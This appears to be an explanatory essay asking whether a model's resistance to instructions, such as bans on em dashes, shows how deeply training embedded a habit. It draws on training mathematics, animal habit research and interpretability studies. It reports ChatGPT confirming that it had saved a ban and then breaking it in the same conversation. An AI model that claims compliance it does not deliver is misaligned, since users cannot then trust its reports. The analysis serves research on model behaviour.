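# Does a Language Model's Resistance to Instructions Show How Deeply a Trained Behavior Is Internalized?

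## Trained habits, instructions and what it means for a habit to run deep

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a sampling program picks one. Developers train the network on very large amounts of text, then on examples and ratings that turn it into an assistant. This training also has stylistic side effects, such as headings in a two-line answer, praise for an ordinary question, or em dashes where a comma would do. A trained habit is a recurring feature of a model's output that training produced and that the task does not call for.

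Users who dislike a model's habit usually tell it to stop, but this sometimes works only in part. An override is an explicit instruction in the prompt to stop or reverse a behavior. A behavior's override resistance is its rate under the override divided by its rate without one. If a model writes ten em dashes per thousand words by default and four when told to write none, the habit's override resistance is 4/10, or 40 percent.

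A high figure may seem to show that the habit runs deep, as we might assume of a person who keeps biting their nails after promising to stop. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays that models wrote with and without restrictions, and concluded that resistance "correlates with how deeply the RLHF procedure embedded the structural tendency" (RLHF is a stage of training, explained below). Freeburg did not measure embedding separately, so this conclusion is an inference from the counts. If it is sound, anyone with a chat window could gauge how deeply a habit is embedded by banning it and counting how often it still appears. Otherwise, that takes access to the network's internals or an expensive retraining run. Such a test would also be useful to developers beyond punctuation, because they need to know how firmly training has built in honesty or the refusal of dangerous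 requests.

### How training produces habits

A phrase can recur often without being a habit. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and they require repeated observations in comparable contexts before applying the label. A technical term recurs because the subject requires it, and reassurance may suit someone who has just disclosed something painful. They also distinguish tics from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good grounds. Phrase counts measure only surface language, so a researcher looking for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

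Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the network passages of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A person has to find a shortcut or a menu to type an em dash, but for a language model the mark is "simply another token", as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) puts it. Producing one takes no more computation than producing a comma. The network therefore learns how often and where to use em dashes from the training text.

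It is unclear which training text leads models to use em dashes. Freeburg points to markdown, a system for formatting plain text in which dashes mark list items and section breaks. Markdown's own syntax doesn't use the em dash, but Freeburg claims that models learn from markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash is the only kind of dash ordinary prose allows. Sean Goedecke, whom Freeburg cites, suspects the source is digitized nineteenth-century books, written when em dashes were most common. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* conjectures that it is heavily edited professional prose. These explanations could all be partly right, and counting the dashes in training corpora, which Freeburg leaves to future work, would help to test them. The tendency can be slight after pretraining alone. Freeburg found four em dashes in 8,186 words from one of Meta's pretrained Llama models.

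A pretrained model continues text in any style and does not yet behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a narrower set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are conversations in which an assistant answers well. The model learns whatever the answers have in common, intended or not, sometimes from very few examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted artificial traits in a small Llama model to test how well the traits could later be blocked. One trait was a tendency to mention goblins in answers. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the prompts in the supervised data, and wrote new responses that favored the trait for 5 percent of the prompts in the next stage's data. Goblins then appeared in half of the model's answers on a set of standard test tasks.

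In the next stage, developers train the model using judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict their ratings as a single score, called the reward. They then adjust the assistant's weights to raise that score. Direct preference optimization achieves a similar result without the second model by training on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Freeburg uses "RLHF" loosely for all training after pretraining.

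The mathematics of this stage shows how a habit can slip in. Training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Bhalla and colleagues build on a known result about the best possible outcome of that trade:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi^*$ is the same probability after ideal training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose two answers differ only in their punctuation, and the raters' mild preference for em dashes produces a reward gap of 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the answer with dashes relative to the one without by $e^{2}$, or about seven, even if nobody asked for dashes. If the concepts that influence the raters are statistically independent,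 the exponent splits into a sum with one term per concept. That sum can include a term for dashes alongside the terms for helpfulness and accuracy, and the developers see only the total.

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Preference training can greatly strengthen a weak tendency but has trouble creating a new one, which is why Bhalla and colleagues also trained in their traits at the supervised stage. Preference training can also weaken a tendency. Freeburg found no em dashes in the output of the version of the same Llama model that Meta had trained as an assistant.

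It is harder to say how much of any real habit comes from this stage. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Juzek and Ward of 21 words that models overuse in scientific abstracts. The study's comparisons of models point to preference training as a plausible contributor, but the exact mechanism remains unsettled. Freeburg infers amplification from differences between companies' models, but concedes that the companies also differ in their data, tokenizers and much else.

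### How an instruction reaches the model

An instruction that bans em dashes only adds text to a finished model's input, because the model has no switch for turning them off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages carry the results of programs such as a web search. Before the network processes the list, software turns it into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins and ends. These markers are conventions the model learns in training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that kept a text constant and changed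 only its role label, had to record the markers separately for each model because different model families mark the same role with different sequences.

An instruction from the company that built the model and a remark from a stranger thus enter the network by the same route. What gives the company's instruction more force is that training rewarded the model for treating text after certain markers as more authoritative. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the intended scheme as an ordering of privilege,

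$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool},$$

with each message a pair of content and privilege level. The content does not settle by itself whether it is an instruction. A sentence in an email that a tool has fetched may be harmless information in one conversation and, in another, amount to a directive that conflicts with the system message. A single message can also hold several instructions, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) observes, and models learn only a small fixed number of tiers, fewer than five.

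OpenAI's scheme has five levels of authority, which cover both the company's written rules and the messages in a conversation. No one can override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions against serious harm, and only OpenAI can override system rules. Developer instructions rank next, followed by user instructions and then guidelines, which even hints in the context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, the document that sets out this scheme, in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in a newsletter, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

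How to interpret a behavior's resistance depends on its place in this hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts tone and style among the guidelines. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and the refusal to help make a bomb is a hard rule that no user can override. A model should therefore obey a user's plain ban on em dashes, and any it still writes show a shortfall in training. If the model keeps refusing to help make a bomb after a user tries to cancel that rule, its training is working as intended. Override resistance is calculated the same way in both cases.

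### What happens inside the network

Suppose a conversation begins with the instruction "do not use em dashes". A few paragraphs into an essay, the model has just written "The plan was simple". A colon, a comma or an em dash could come next.

The weights are the same in this conversation as in every other. What the ban changes is the activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh while processing a particular text. It computes them in a series of steps, the layers, of which large models have dozens. Each layer has a part called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens and so lets a ban from far back in the text bear on the present word, and a part that transforms the information at one position. Neither part replaces what was there. Each adds its result to a running list of numbers for that position, called the residual stream:

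$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{what the layer adds}$$

The network therefore adds contributions that favor an em dash and contributions from the ban into the same sum. After the last layer, it turns that sum into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, software raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of all the results.

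An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a ban on em dashes. Suppose the logits without the ban are 3 for the em dash, 2 for the colon and 1 for the comma, ignoring all other tokens. The em dash then has a probability of 67 percent. If the ban lowers its logit by 4, the probability falls to 3.5 percent, about a twentieth of what it was. In a model with a stronger habit, where the em dash has a logit of 6 and a probability of 98 percent, the same ban leaves it at 42 percent, over two fifths of what it was. In this comparison, resistance reflects the strength of the habit. But the weaker habit would also keep over two fifths of its original probability if the ban lowered the logit by only 1.6, perhaps because the instruction was far away or badly worded. The surviving share alone therefore doesn't show whether the habit was strong or the ban had a weak effect.

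Researchers treat the activations at one position as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space whose strength correlates with a concept or behavior. A common way to find one is to run the network on texts that show the behavior and on neutral texts, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Bhalla and colleagues found directions for their planted traits this way, and the same method could be applied to essays with many em dashes and essays with none. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information out of activations. For example, it might predict, just after "The plan was simple", whether a ban on em dashes is in force. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. Steering tests this more directly. Researchers add a direction to the activations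 as the model runs, or remove it, and see whether the behavior changes. The best-known target is a direction for refusing requests.

### Four senses of "internalized"

People who call a habit deeply internalized may have any of four things in mind, and each calls for a different experiment.

People who say a trained habit runs deep may mean that it survives instructions. This is depth under instruction, and override resistance measures it directly. An instruction banning the habit doesn't change the weights, so once the instruction is gone from the context, the model is exactly what it was before.

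People who say a habit runs deep may mean that it survives further training. To test this for a habit of using em dashes, one could fine-tune the model on essays without them and count how many essays it takes before the dashes stop. Developers call it unlearning when they train or edit a model to remove a particular piece of knowledge or ability. A behavior that has disappeared from the output may still be easy to restore, so researchers also look at relearning speed, which is how little new training it takes to bring the behavior back.

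Depth in representation concerns how the network encodes the habit, including whether many parts of it contribute and whether the habit can be removed without disturbing something else. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a small Llama model from learning a single formatting habit during preference training. When they targeted bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables, the other four generally declined too. The probes they used to filter the training data were meant to detect one attribute but were apparently detecting decorated text in general. Detectors based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many narrow features, affected the other attributes less but also removed less formatting overall. The counts are objective, since a program can search for a dash or an emoji. However, they come from one model of modest size and from interventions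 made while it was learning, so they are weak evidence about how hard it would be to separate an em dash habit from related habits in a finished commercial model. They do make it doubtful that the habit is always encoded separately enough to be removed alone.

A habit can run deep in the sense that it generalizes well beyond the examples that taught it. A model that learned to use dashes from essays might also use them in emails, code comments and answers in French. Developers do not fully control how far a habit spreads. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. When Bhalla and colleagues removed training pairs that taught a model to write questionable fan fiction, preference training still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They suggest that related examples, such as ordinary fan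 fiction, strengthened it indirectly. They also found a larger body of the questionable material in the earlier supervised data, which would fit that explanation, though they did not isolate the cause.

By these definitions, a habit can run deep in one sense and not in another. An actor can drop a native accent when a director asks and still speak with it at home. A model could follow every instruction to avoid em dashes, yet need a lot of retraining before it stopped using them by default. It could also ignore such instructions but lose the habit after retraining on a few hundred examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether the senses are correlated in real models.

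### The argument in four premises

Anyone who treats a habit's stubbornness as evidence of its depth, and then applies the lesson to refusal or honesty, needs four claims.

1. Override resistance measures the strength of the habit and not something else. When 40 percent of the em dashes survive a ban, the reason has to be a strong pull toward em dashes. It cannot be the wording of the ban, its place in the conversation or a general weakness at following instructions.

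2. That strength tracks how the network represents the habit and how hard the habit is to remove. Between two models, the one that keeps more of its em dashes under a ban should also be the one in which steering or retraining has more trouble getting rid of them.

3. The same strength predicts how widely the habit generalizes. The dashes that best withstand a ban in essays should be the ones that also turn up in emails, in code comments and in kinds of text that training never covered.

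4. What holds for minor habits holds for behaviors that matter more. If resistance is a good guide to the depth of an em dash habit, it should be a good guide to the depth of a model's refusals or its honesty.

The second and third premises both presuppose the first, but either could be true without the other, and all three could hold for punctuation while the fourth failed. If all four were true, counting the em dashes a model still uses when told not to would be an easy way to measure how training had shaped it, and a similar count of refusals that persist despite instructions would show how much retraining it would take to remove them.

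## What a stubborn habit can show, and how stubbornness is measured

When a model keeps using em dashes after being told not to, there are two opposite explanations. Training may have made dashes so much a part of how the model writes that an instruction can't remove them. Or the dash may be a reflex, triggered by the end of a clause and poorly connected to anything the network has computed about what the user wants. People show both kinds of persistence. A vegetarian turns down meat however hard the host presses, because the rule matters to them. A driver who moved house last week turns into the old street despite knowing where they now live. An observer who recorded only that each behavior continued despite a good reason to stop would score the two the same. Developers who want a model's honesty to be deeply internalized are hoping for the vegetarian's kind of persistence.

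### Persistence after the goal has changed

Psychologists use the outcome-devaluation test to tell such cases apart in animals. *Investigating habits*, a review of research methods, describes the version that Adams published in 1982. Rats learned to press a lever for food. To make them dislike the food, Adams then paired it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and put the rats back at the lever with the food supply switched off. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses simply because the lever is there should press as before. Because no food arrives during the test, the rat can't learn then that pressing brings something unpleasant, so any change has to come from what it already knows.

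Rats with moderate training pressed less, while rats with much more training kept pressing. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it depends on the food's current value and a habit if it doesn't, which is a narrower sense of the word than people use when they complain about a model's habits. Like the driver in the old street, the heavily trained rat keeps going because its behavior no longer depends on the original reason for it, not because it has come to care more about the lever.

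More training does not always have this effect. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters less than what the animal experiences during it. A rat that has settled into steady pressing no longer notices that pressing more brings more food. Short training also produces habits when pressing and food are only loosely related. Dickinson wrote that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit". *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that in many devaluation experiments, behavior stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. So even in animals, persistence is better evidence of the kind of training than of the amount.

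The effect is harder to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 with participants who pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long training. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, after either 6 or 99 training trials. The experimenters then disconnected the shocks to one wrist and told the students they had done so. Presses for that wrist fell by 74 percent on average and presses for the other by 2 percent, with no significant difference between short and long training. In a close copy of the snack experiment, one group averaged about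 2,100 presses in a day and the other about 11,400 over three days, and both cut back equally.

Some pressing for worthless outcomes persisted in all five experiments, but the researchers could not increase it by adding training. This makes it harder to use the share of a behavior that survives as a measure of how thoroughly training instilled it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that a different test, in which responding prevents the reward, also failed to show stronger habits after more training.

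*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game-like phone app that did produce habits with longer training. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) trained people on a maze game for 200 or 600 trials and then swapped some of the keys. The group with longer training made more errors that fitted the old keys, but mainly in the first 1.5 seconds of a response. By the third second the difference had largely gone, because people corrected themselves. Long training therefore probably strengthens habits in people, but they can usually overrule them when they have time to think. A test that gives them that time mostly measures how well they overrule their habits.

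### Strong habit, weak control or a ban that did not register

De Wit and colleagues point out that the devaluation test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so it can't show whether a person who keeps responding has a strong habit or weak control. Replication would not fix this. They suspect weak control in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value. A model that keeps writing em dashes after being told not to may likewise have a strong trained tendency to use them, or it may be bad at applying this sort of instruction.

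People may also seem habitual because the devaluation did not work on them. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people who seemed habitual in the snack experiments still wanted the snack. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money so that the devalued outcome now cost the student something. Two thirds of the students adjusted their behavior strongly. The rest, who looked more habitual, also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant, and habit-like behavior was more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behavior changed was modest (0.32), and weaker still in two earlier datasets that they reanalyzed. Even so, it is a good reason to check that the devaluation worked for each person before calling their behavior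 a habit.

A ban on em dashes needs a similar check. One could ask the model, in the same conversation, which of several sentences break the rule. If it picks the right sentences and then writes a dash two lines later, it is like the driver in that it understands the rule but still breaks it. If it picks the wrong ones, it may not understand the rule, so the dashes it still writes are weak evidence of habit.

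Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment that would separate strong habit from weak control. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length to give particular responses to particular cues. They would then make one reward worthless and test, without feedback, whether each copy persists in the response that earned it. If strong habit explains the persistence, only the copy with long training should persist. Its knowledge of which response earns which reward should be intact, and silencing the internal pathway from cue to response should make it responsive to the change in reward. If weak control explains the persistence, both copies should persist, their knowledge of the rewards should be poor, and silencing the pathway should not help.

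They put most weight on the silencing, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about habits and could behave as that text describes without having one. To silence a habit, researchers must distinguish the parts of the network that produce it from the rest, which may not be possible in a given model. The comparison of training lengths is easier to adapt. A researcher could fine-tune copies of a model on different numbers of dash-heavy essays and see whether the share of dashes that remains after a ban rises with the number of essays. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues hold that any valid index of habit strength has to pass a test of this kind.

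The analogy between rats and chatbots has limits. A ban is most like a version of the test in which experimenters tell people that certain coins now lose them points. But a model in a chat isn't working for a reward, so the ban does not make one less valuable. The lesson from the animal research that still applies is that persistence can have several causes.

### Counting em dashes

Override resistance, $R$, is the share of a behavior that remains when an instruction bans it. It measures how much the behavior persists, but not why. $R$ is 0 when the ban works completely and 1 when the ban has no effect, and it is undefined for a model that never shows the behavior.

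Freeburg gives the most direct figures for em dashes. The main experiment covered twelve models from five companies. Each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, once with no restrictions and once with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. That instruction doesn't mention em dashes, so using them despite it isn't strictly override resistance. Only four of the models were also tested under a third condition, which added "Do not use em dashes." The table gives their em dashes per 1,000 words, with $R$ calculated from the first and third columns of figures.

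| Model | No restriction | No markdown | No markdown, no em dashes | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 under an outright ban used more em dashes than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg counted in eight published essays by people, whose authors were under no ban at all. (The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so the average is a loose standard.)

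DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 started from almost the same rate of dash use, but DeepSeek kept 18 percent of its dashes and Claude kept none. A habit's baseline rate therefore doesn't determine how strongly it resists instructions. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* makes a similar distinction in animal learning. It treats how fast an animal responds and how well its responding withstands disruption as separable, and compares them to a moving body's velocity and mass. For language models, this comparison omits the possibility that the same instruction is a stronger disruption for one model than for another. Claude almost stopped using dashes when told only to avoid markdown. It apparently took the instruction as a general request for plain prose, while GPT-4.1 took it much more narrowly. That looks like a difference in how the two models respond to instructions, though a weaker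 dash habit in Claude could contribute.

One result does support habit as the explanation. When told to avoid markdown, GPT-4.1 dropped from 6.27 markdown features per 1,000 words to none, and eleven of the twelve models reached zero. So the dashes that GPT-4.1 kept do not come from a general inability to follow formatting instructions. Still, dashes may be harder to avoid than headings because they are less conspicuous and can appear at the end of any clause. A fairer comparison would ban another punctuation mark that the model uses just as often, such as parentheses, and check whether a third of those remain too.

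The score also depends on the task. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics, GPT-4.1 went from 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words to 6.97 under the ban, an $R$ of 50 percent, compared with 34 percent in the short essays. Freeburg's explanation is that longer texts need more transitions, which could raise the rate without a ban but doesn't explain why a larger share remains under one. Two other possible causes are that the instruction is further away by the end of a long essay, and that every dash the model has already written becomes part of the text it is continuing. With only three topics, the difference might also be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 again fell to zero, from 12.91 dashes per 1,000 words, a higher starting rate than GPT-4.1 had in the short essays.

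These samples are small, and Freeburg reports high variance between individual essays. Four of the models wrote unrestricted essays in two separate experiments, which gives some idea of the noise. GPT-5.4 produced 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words in one and 0.75 in the other, and DeepSeek V3 produced 6.95 and 8.66. A model can also produce zero dashes by chance. If its true rate under a ban is 0.3 dashes per 1,000 words, it will produce none in 10,000 words about 5 percent of the time, assuming that dashes occur independently. For Claude, a true rate of 0.3 would mean an $R$ of under 4 percent, so its zero is still evidence of low resistance. For GPT-5.4, with a baseline of 0.75, the same rate would mean an $R$ of 40 percent, so its zero is compatible with it being more resistant than GPT-4.1.

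The arithmetic of probabilities adds a further complication. Let $p$ be the probability of a dash at some point in the text when nothing forbids it, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls semantic pressure, and suppose that the ban lowers the dash's logit by $\delta$. The share of that probability that survives is

$$R = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)\,e^{\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 4$, a dash with a probability of 1 percent keeps 1.8 percent of that probability, and one with a probability of 10 percent keeps 2.0 percent. A tenfold difference in the strength of the habit therefore barely changes $R$. Where dashes are one option among many, $R$ measures almost only the force of the ban. It reflects the strength of the habit only where a dash is close to certain, as in the earlier example with a probability of 98 percent. A count over whole essays includes both kinds of places, and Freeburg's counts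 do not show the proportion of each.

### A correlation with one variable

Freeburg claims that resistance correlates with depth but measured only resistance. As it stands, the claim is circular, because GPT-4.1's continued use of dashes after being told not to use them is both the evidence that training embedded the habit deeply and the behavior that depth is supposed to explain.

Freeburg's data contain two candidates for an independent measure: the baseline dash rate and the change that assistant training made to a pretrained model. Among the four models that faced the ban, the order of the baseline rates matches the order of resistance, but four models are few, and the gap between DeepSeek and Claude shows that the match is loose. The orders don't match under the milder instruction against markdown, where GPT-4o Mini, with 4.16 dashes per 1,000 words, lost none of them and Claude Haiku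 3.5, with 7.51, lost nearly all. Freeburg could measure the change from assistant training only for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose few dashes disappeared in training, so there was no habit left to ban. Freeburg also concedes that the wider theory is hard to test, since it attributes high dash rates to training that amplified the tendency and low ones to training that suppressed it.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gives an example of a second measurement, using word associations instead of punctuation. Wang tells the model that in this document "doctor" means "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", but the familiar association favors "hospital". Wang measures the strength of that association separately, with a prompt that contains no redefinition. To measure interference, Wang repeats the task with a neutral word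 such as "class" in place of "doctor", and calculates how much larger the lead of "forest" over "hospital" is in that version. Both versions require the model to follow the same kind of instruction, so the comparison largely removes the effect of any general weakness at following such instructions.

The familiar meaning interfered, on average, in all 11 models that Wang tested, and stronger associations interfered more, though the effect of strength was small. Wang measures both in nats, units of log-probability in which one nat is a factor of about 2.7. With other influences held constant, an association one nat stronger came with 0.11 nats more interference. Strength made no detectable difference when the redefinition turned a word into its opposite, such as "small" meaning "big". Models with instruction training showed 0.74 nats less interference than comparable models without it. By these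 estimates, instruction training reduced interference about as much as weakening the association by six or seven nats, or several hundredfold.

Wang's experiment measured both quantities in Freeburg's claim and showed a real but weak relation between them. It tested word associations rather than stylistic habits, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. If the same relation holds for em dashes, part of the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude reflects the strength of the habit, and a good deal of it may reflect how each company taught its model to follow instructions.

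### ChatGPT learns to obey

The best-known stubborn habit of this kind was ChatGPT's use of em dashes. In the first post of a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user describes banning them outright. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had understood and saved the preference, but kept using em dashes in the same conversation. Another user selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove its em dash, but the new version still had one. Someone else suggested telling ChatGPT that it was a student whose professor would fail it for a single em dash.

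These are anecdotes from annoyed people, but they fit the driver better than the vegetarian. ChatGPT agreed to stop using em dashes and then kept using them, without defending them or declining the instruction. Its agreement is weak evidence that it had registered the rule, because an assistant would typically reply "understood, no more em dashes" in any case. The request to edit a single sentence is more informative. People in the maze experiment corrected their slips when they had a little more time, but a second attempt at the sentence didn't help ChatGPT.

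In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey the ban on em dashes if users put it in their custom instructions, a settings field whose text applies to every conversation. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes Altman calling this a "small-but-happy win". Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* notes that ChatGPT had previously ignored such instructions. OpenAI confirmed the improvement but limited it to users who explicitly ask, and em dashes remained in the default output, according to heise's *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes*.

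By this account, the dash rate under the ban fell but the habit remained. If override resistance measured how deeply training had built in the dash, this drop would mean that the habit had suddenly become shallower, even though it still appeared in ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI improved how ChatGPT follows this instruction. It could have trained the model on conversations that contain the ban, or given custom instructions more weight, and either would lower $R$ without changing the habit. The improvement also seems not to have applied everywhere. When Freeburg tested GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's developer interface in February and March 2026, with the ban in the prompt, a third of the dashes remained.

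The episode doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the habit weakened. Suppose ChatGPT's dashes came mostly at points where a dash was almost certain. If OpenAI's changes had lowered the probability there from 99.9 to 98 percent, nobody would have noticed a difference in ordinary answers. Yet by the formula above, with $\delta = 4$, the share of dashes that survived a ban would have dropped from 95 to 48 percent. Checking this would require the model's probabilities before and after the change, or at least counts from known versions. OpenAI published neither with its announcement, and the people who complained on the forum did not say which model produced the dashes. Wu and colleagues ask researchers to record exact versions for this reason. In September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version that repeats itself less and kept the old name, so two measurements of habits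 under that name could have come from different networks.

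## Why an instruction fails inside the network

A model writes a banned word when the pull toward the word is stronger than the push against it. The pull is the model's tendency to write the word when nothing forbids it, and the push is whatever the ban does to reduce that tendency. Override resistance therefore measures the strength of the habit, as the first premise assumes, only if the push is about the same in all the cases being compared. To check this, a researcher has to measure the pull separately and then examine how the ban changes the network's computation, which requires a model with public weights.

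### Measuring the pull

Shailesh Rana, an independent researcher, did both in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion weights and 28 layers. (Rana has since corrected errors in the first version and rerun every experiment, so figures quoted from that version are out of date.) Each of the study's 2,500 prompts has one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is". The prompts cover idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and some surreal invented scenes. Rana accepted a prompt only if another language model gave the intended answer without having seen it. Qwen then received each prompt in two versions. One asked for exactly one English word, and the other also told the model not to use the natural answer.

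Rana measures the pull as semantic pressure, written $P_0$, which here is the probability, without the ban, that the answer's first word is the target. The same word can take several forms, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", so Rana adds up their probabilities:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot P(\text{word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here $V$ is the set of forms. The first factor is the probability of the tokens that spell the form $v$, and the second is the probability that the word ends there, which keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

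With the ban in force, Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the forbidden word. The curve that best fits the results is

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6 percent. For a word with a pressure of 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the predicted rate is about 39 percent. The observed violation rate also rises, from 5 percent of answers in the lowest fifth of the pressure range to 44 percent in the highest, so greater pressure does make violations more common, as the premise requires.

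The curve is much better at predicting averages than individual answers. It fits the average rates of the five pressure bands closely ($R^2$ of 0.93). For individual answers, its pseudo-$R^2$ is only 0.165, on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall average and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Prompts with the same pressure often had very different violation rates.

Override resistance is the violation rate divided by the pressure. On the fitted curve, it is roughly 64 percent at a pressure of 0.1, 34 percent at 0.5 and 43 percent at 0.9, so it is highest at the lowest of these three pressures. If every ban lowered the forbidden word's logit by the same amount, resistance would rise steadily with pressure, so the amount must vary a good deal from prompt to prompt.

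### Equal pull, unequal push

Rana's next comparison holds the pull nearly constant. A prompt counts as a failure if the forbidden word appears when the model always picks the most likely token. Of the 903 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, 438 were failures and 465 were successes. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures. Rana points out that part of this gap follows from the definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word keeps a high probability. But the nearly even split among the prompts with the strongest pull shows that pull alone doesn't determine the outcome.

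The attention figures show no sign that the model overlooked the words "Do not" when it failed. At the point where the answer begins, the model put 0.6 percent of its attention on "Do not" in both high-pressure failures and successes. It put 1.1 percent on the forbidden word in the failures and 1.2 percent in the successes. However, attention shows where a layer gets its information, not what the network does with it.

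To find where the two groups diverge, Rana used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after a given layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word's probability is close to zero in every group up to layer 21 (counting from 0) and emerges in the last six layers, 22 to 27. Without the ban, it rises together in high-pressure failures and successes, ending at 0.94 and 0.93. With the ban, it still ends at 0.86 in the failures, but in the successes it peaks around layer 25 and then drops to 0.22.

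Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Both add to the residual stream, so Rana could calculate how much each contributed to the forbidden word's final logit. In high-pressure failures, with the ban in force, the feed-forward part of layer 27 added 12.4 to the logit and attention subtracted 0.8. In successes, the feed-forward part added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2.

Without the ban, the contributions were nearly the same in failures and successes, so the ban must have changed what the feed-forward part adds, and changed it differently in the two groups. That difference is several times larger than the difference in attention. The results therefore don't show that the feed-forward part holds the habit while attention carries the instruction. The pull and the push don't correspond to two separate components that a researcher could measure one at a time.

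These figures are correlations, so Rana tested for causes with activation patching on 250 prompts. Rana ran the model with the ban and, at the position where the answer begins, replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from a run without the ban. Up to layer 17, the swap changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still pick up the ban from elsewhere in the prompt. In prompts where the ban worked, the swap raised the probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the final layer, so a swap there restores the output the model would have given without the ban, and 0.38 is the full amount of suppression in these prompts. Most of that suppression reaches the answer position only in the last few layers.

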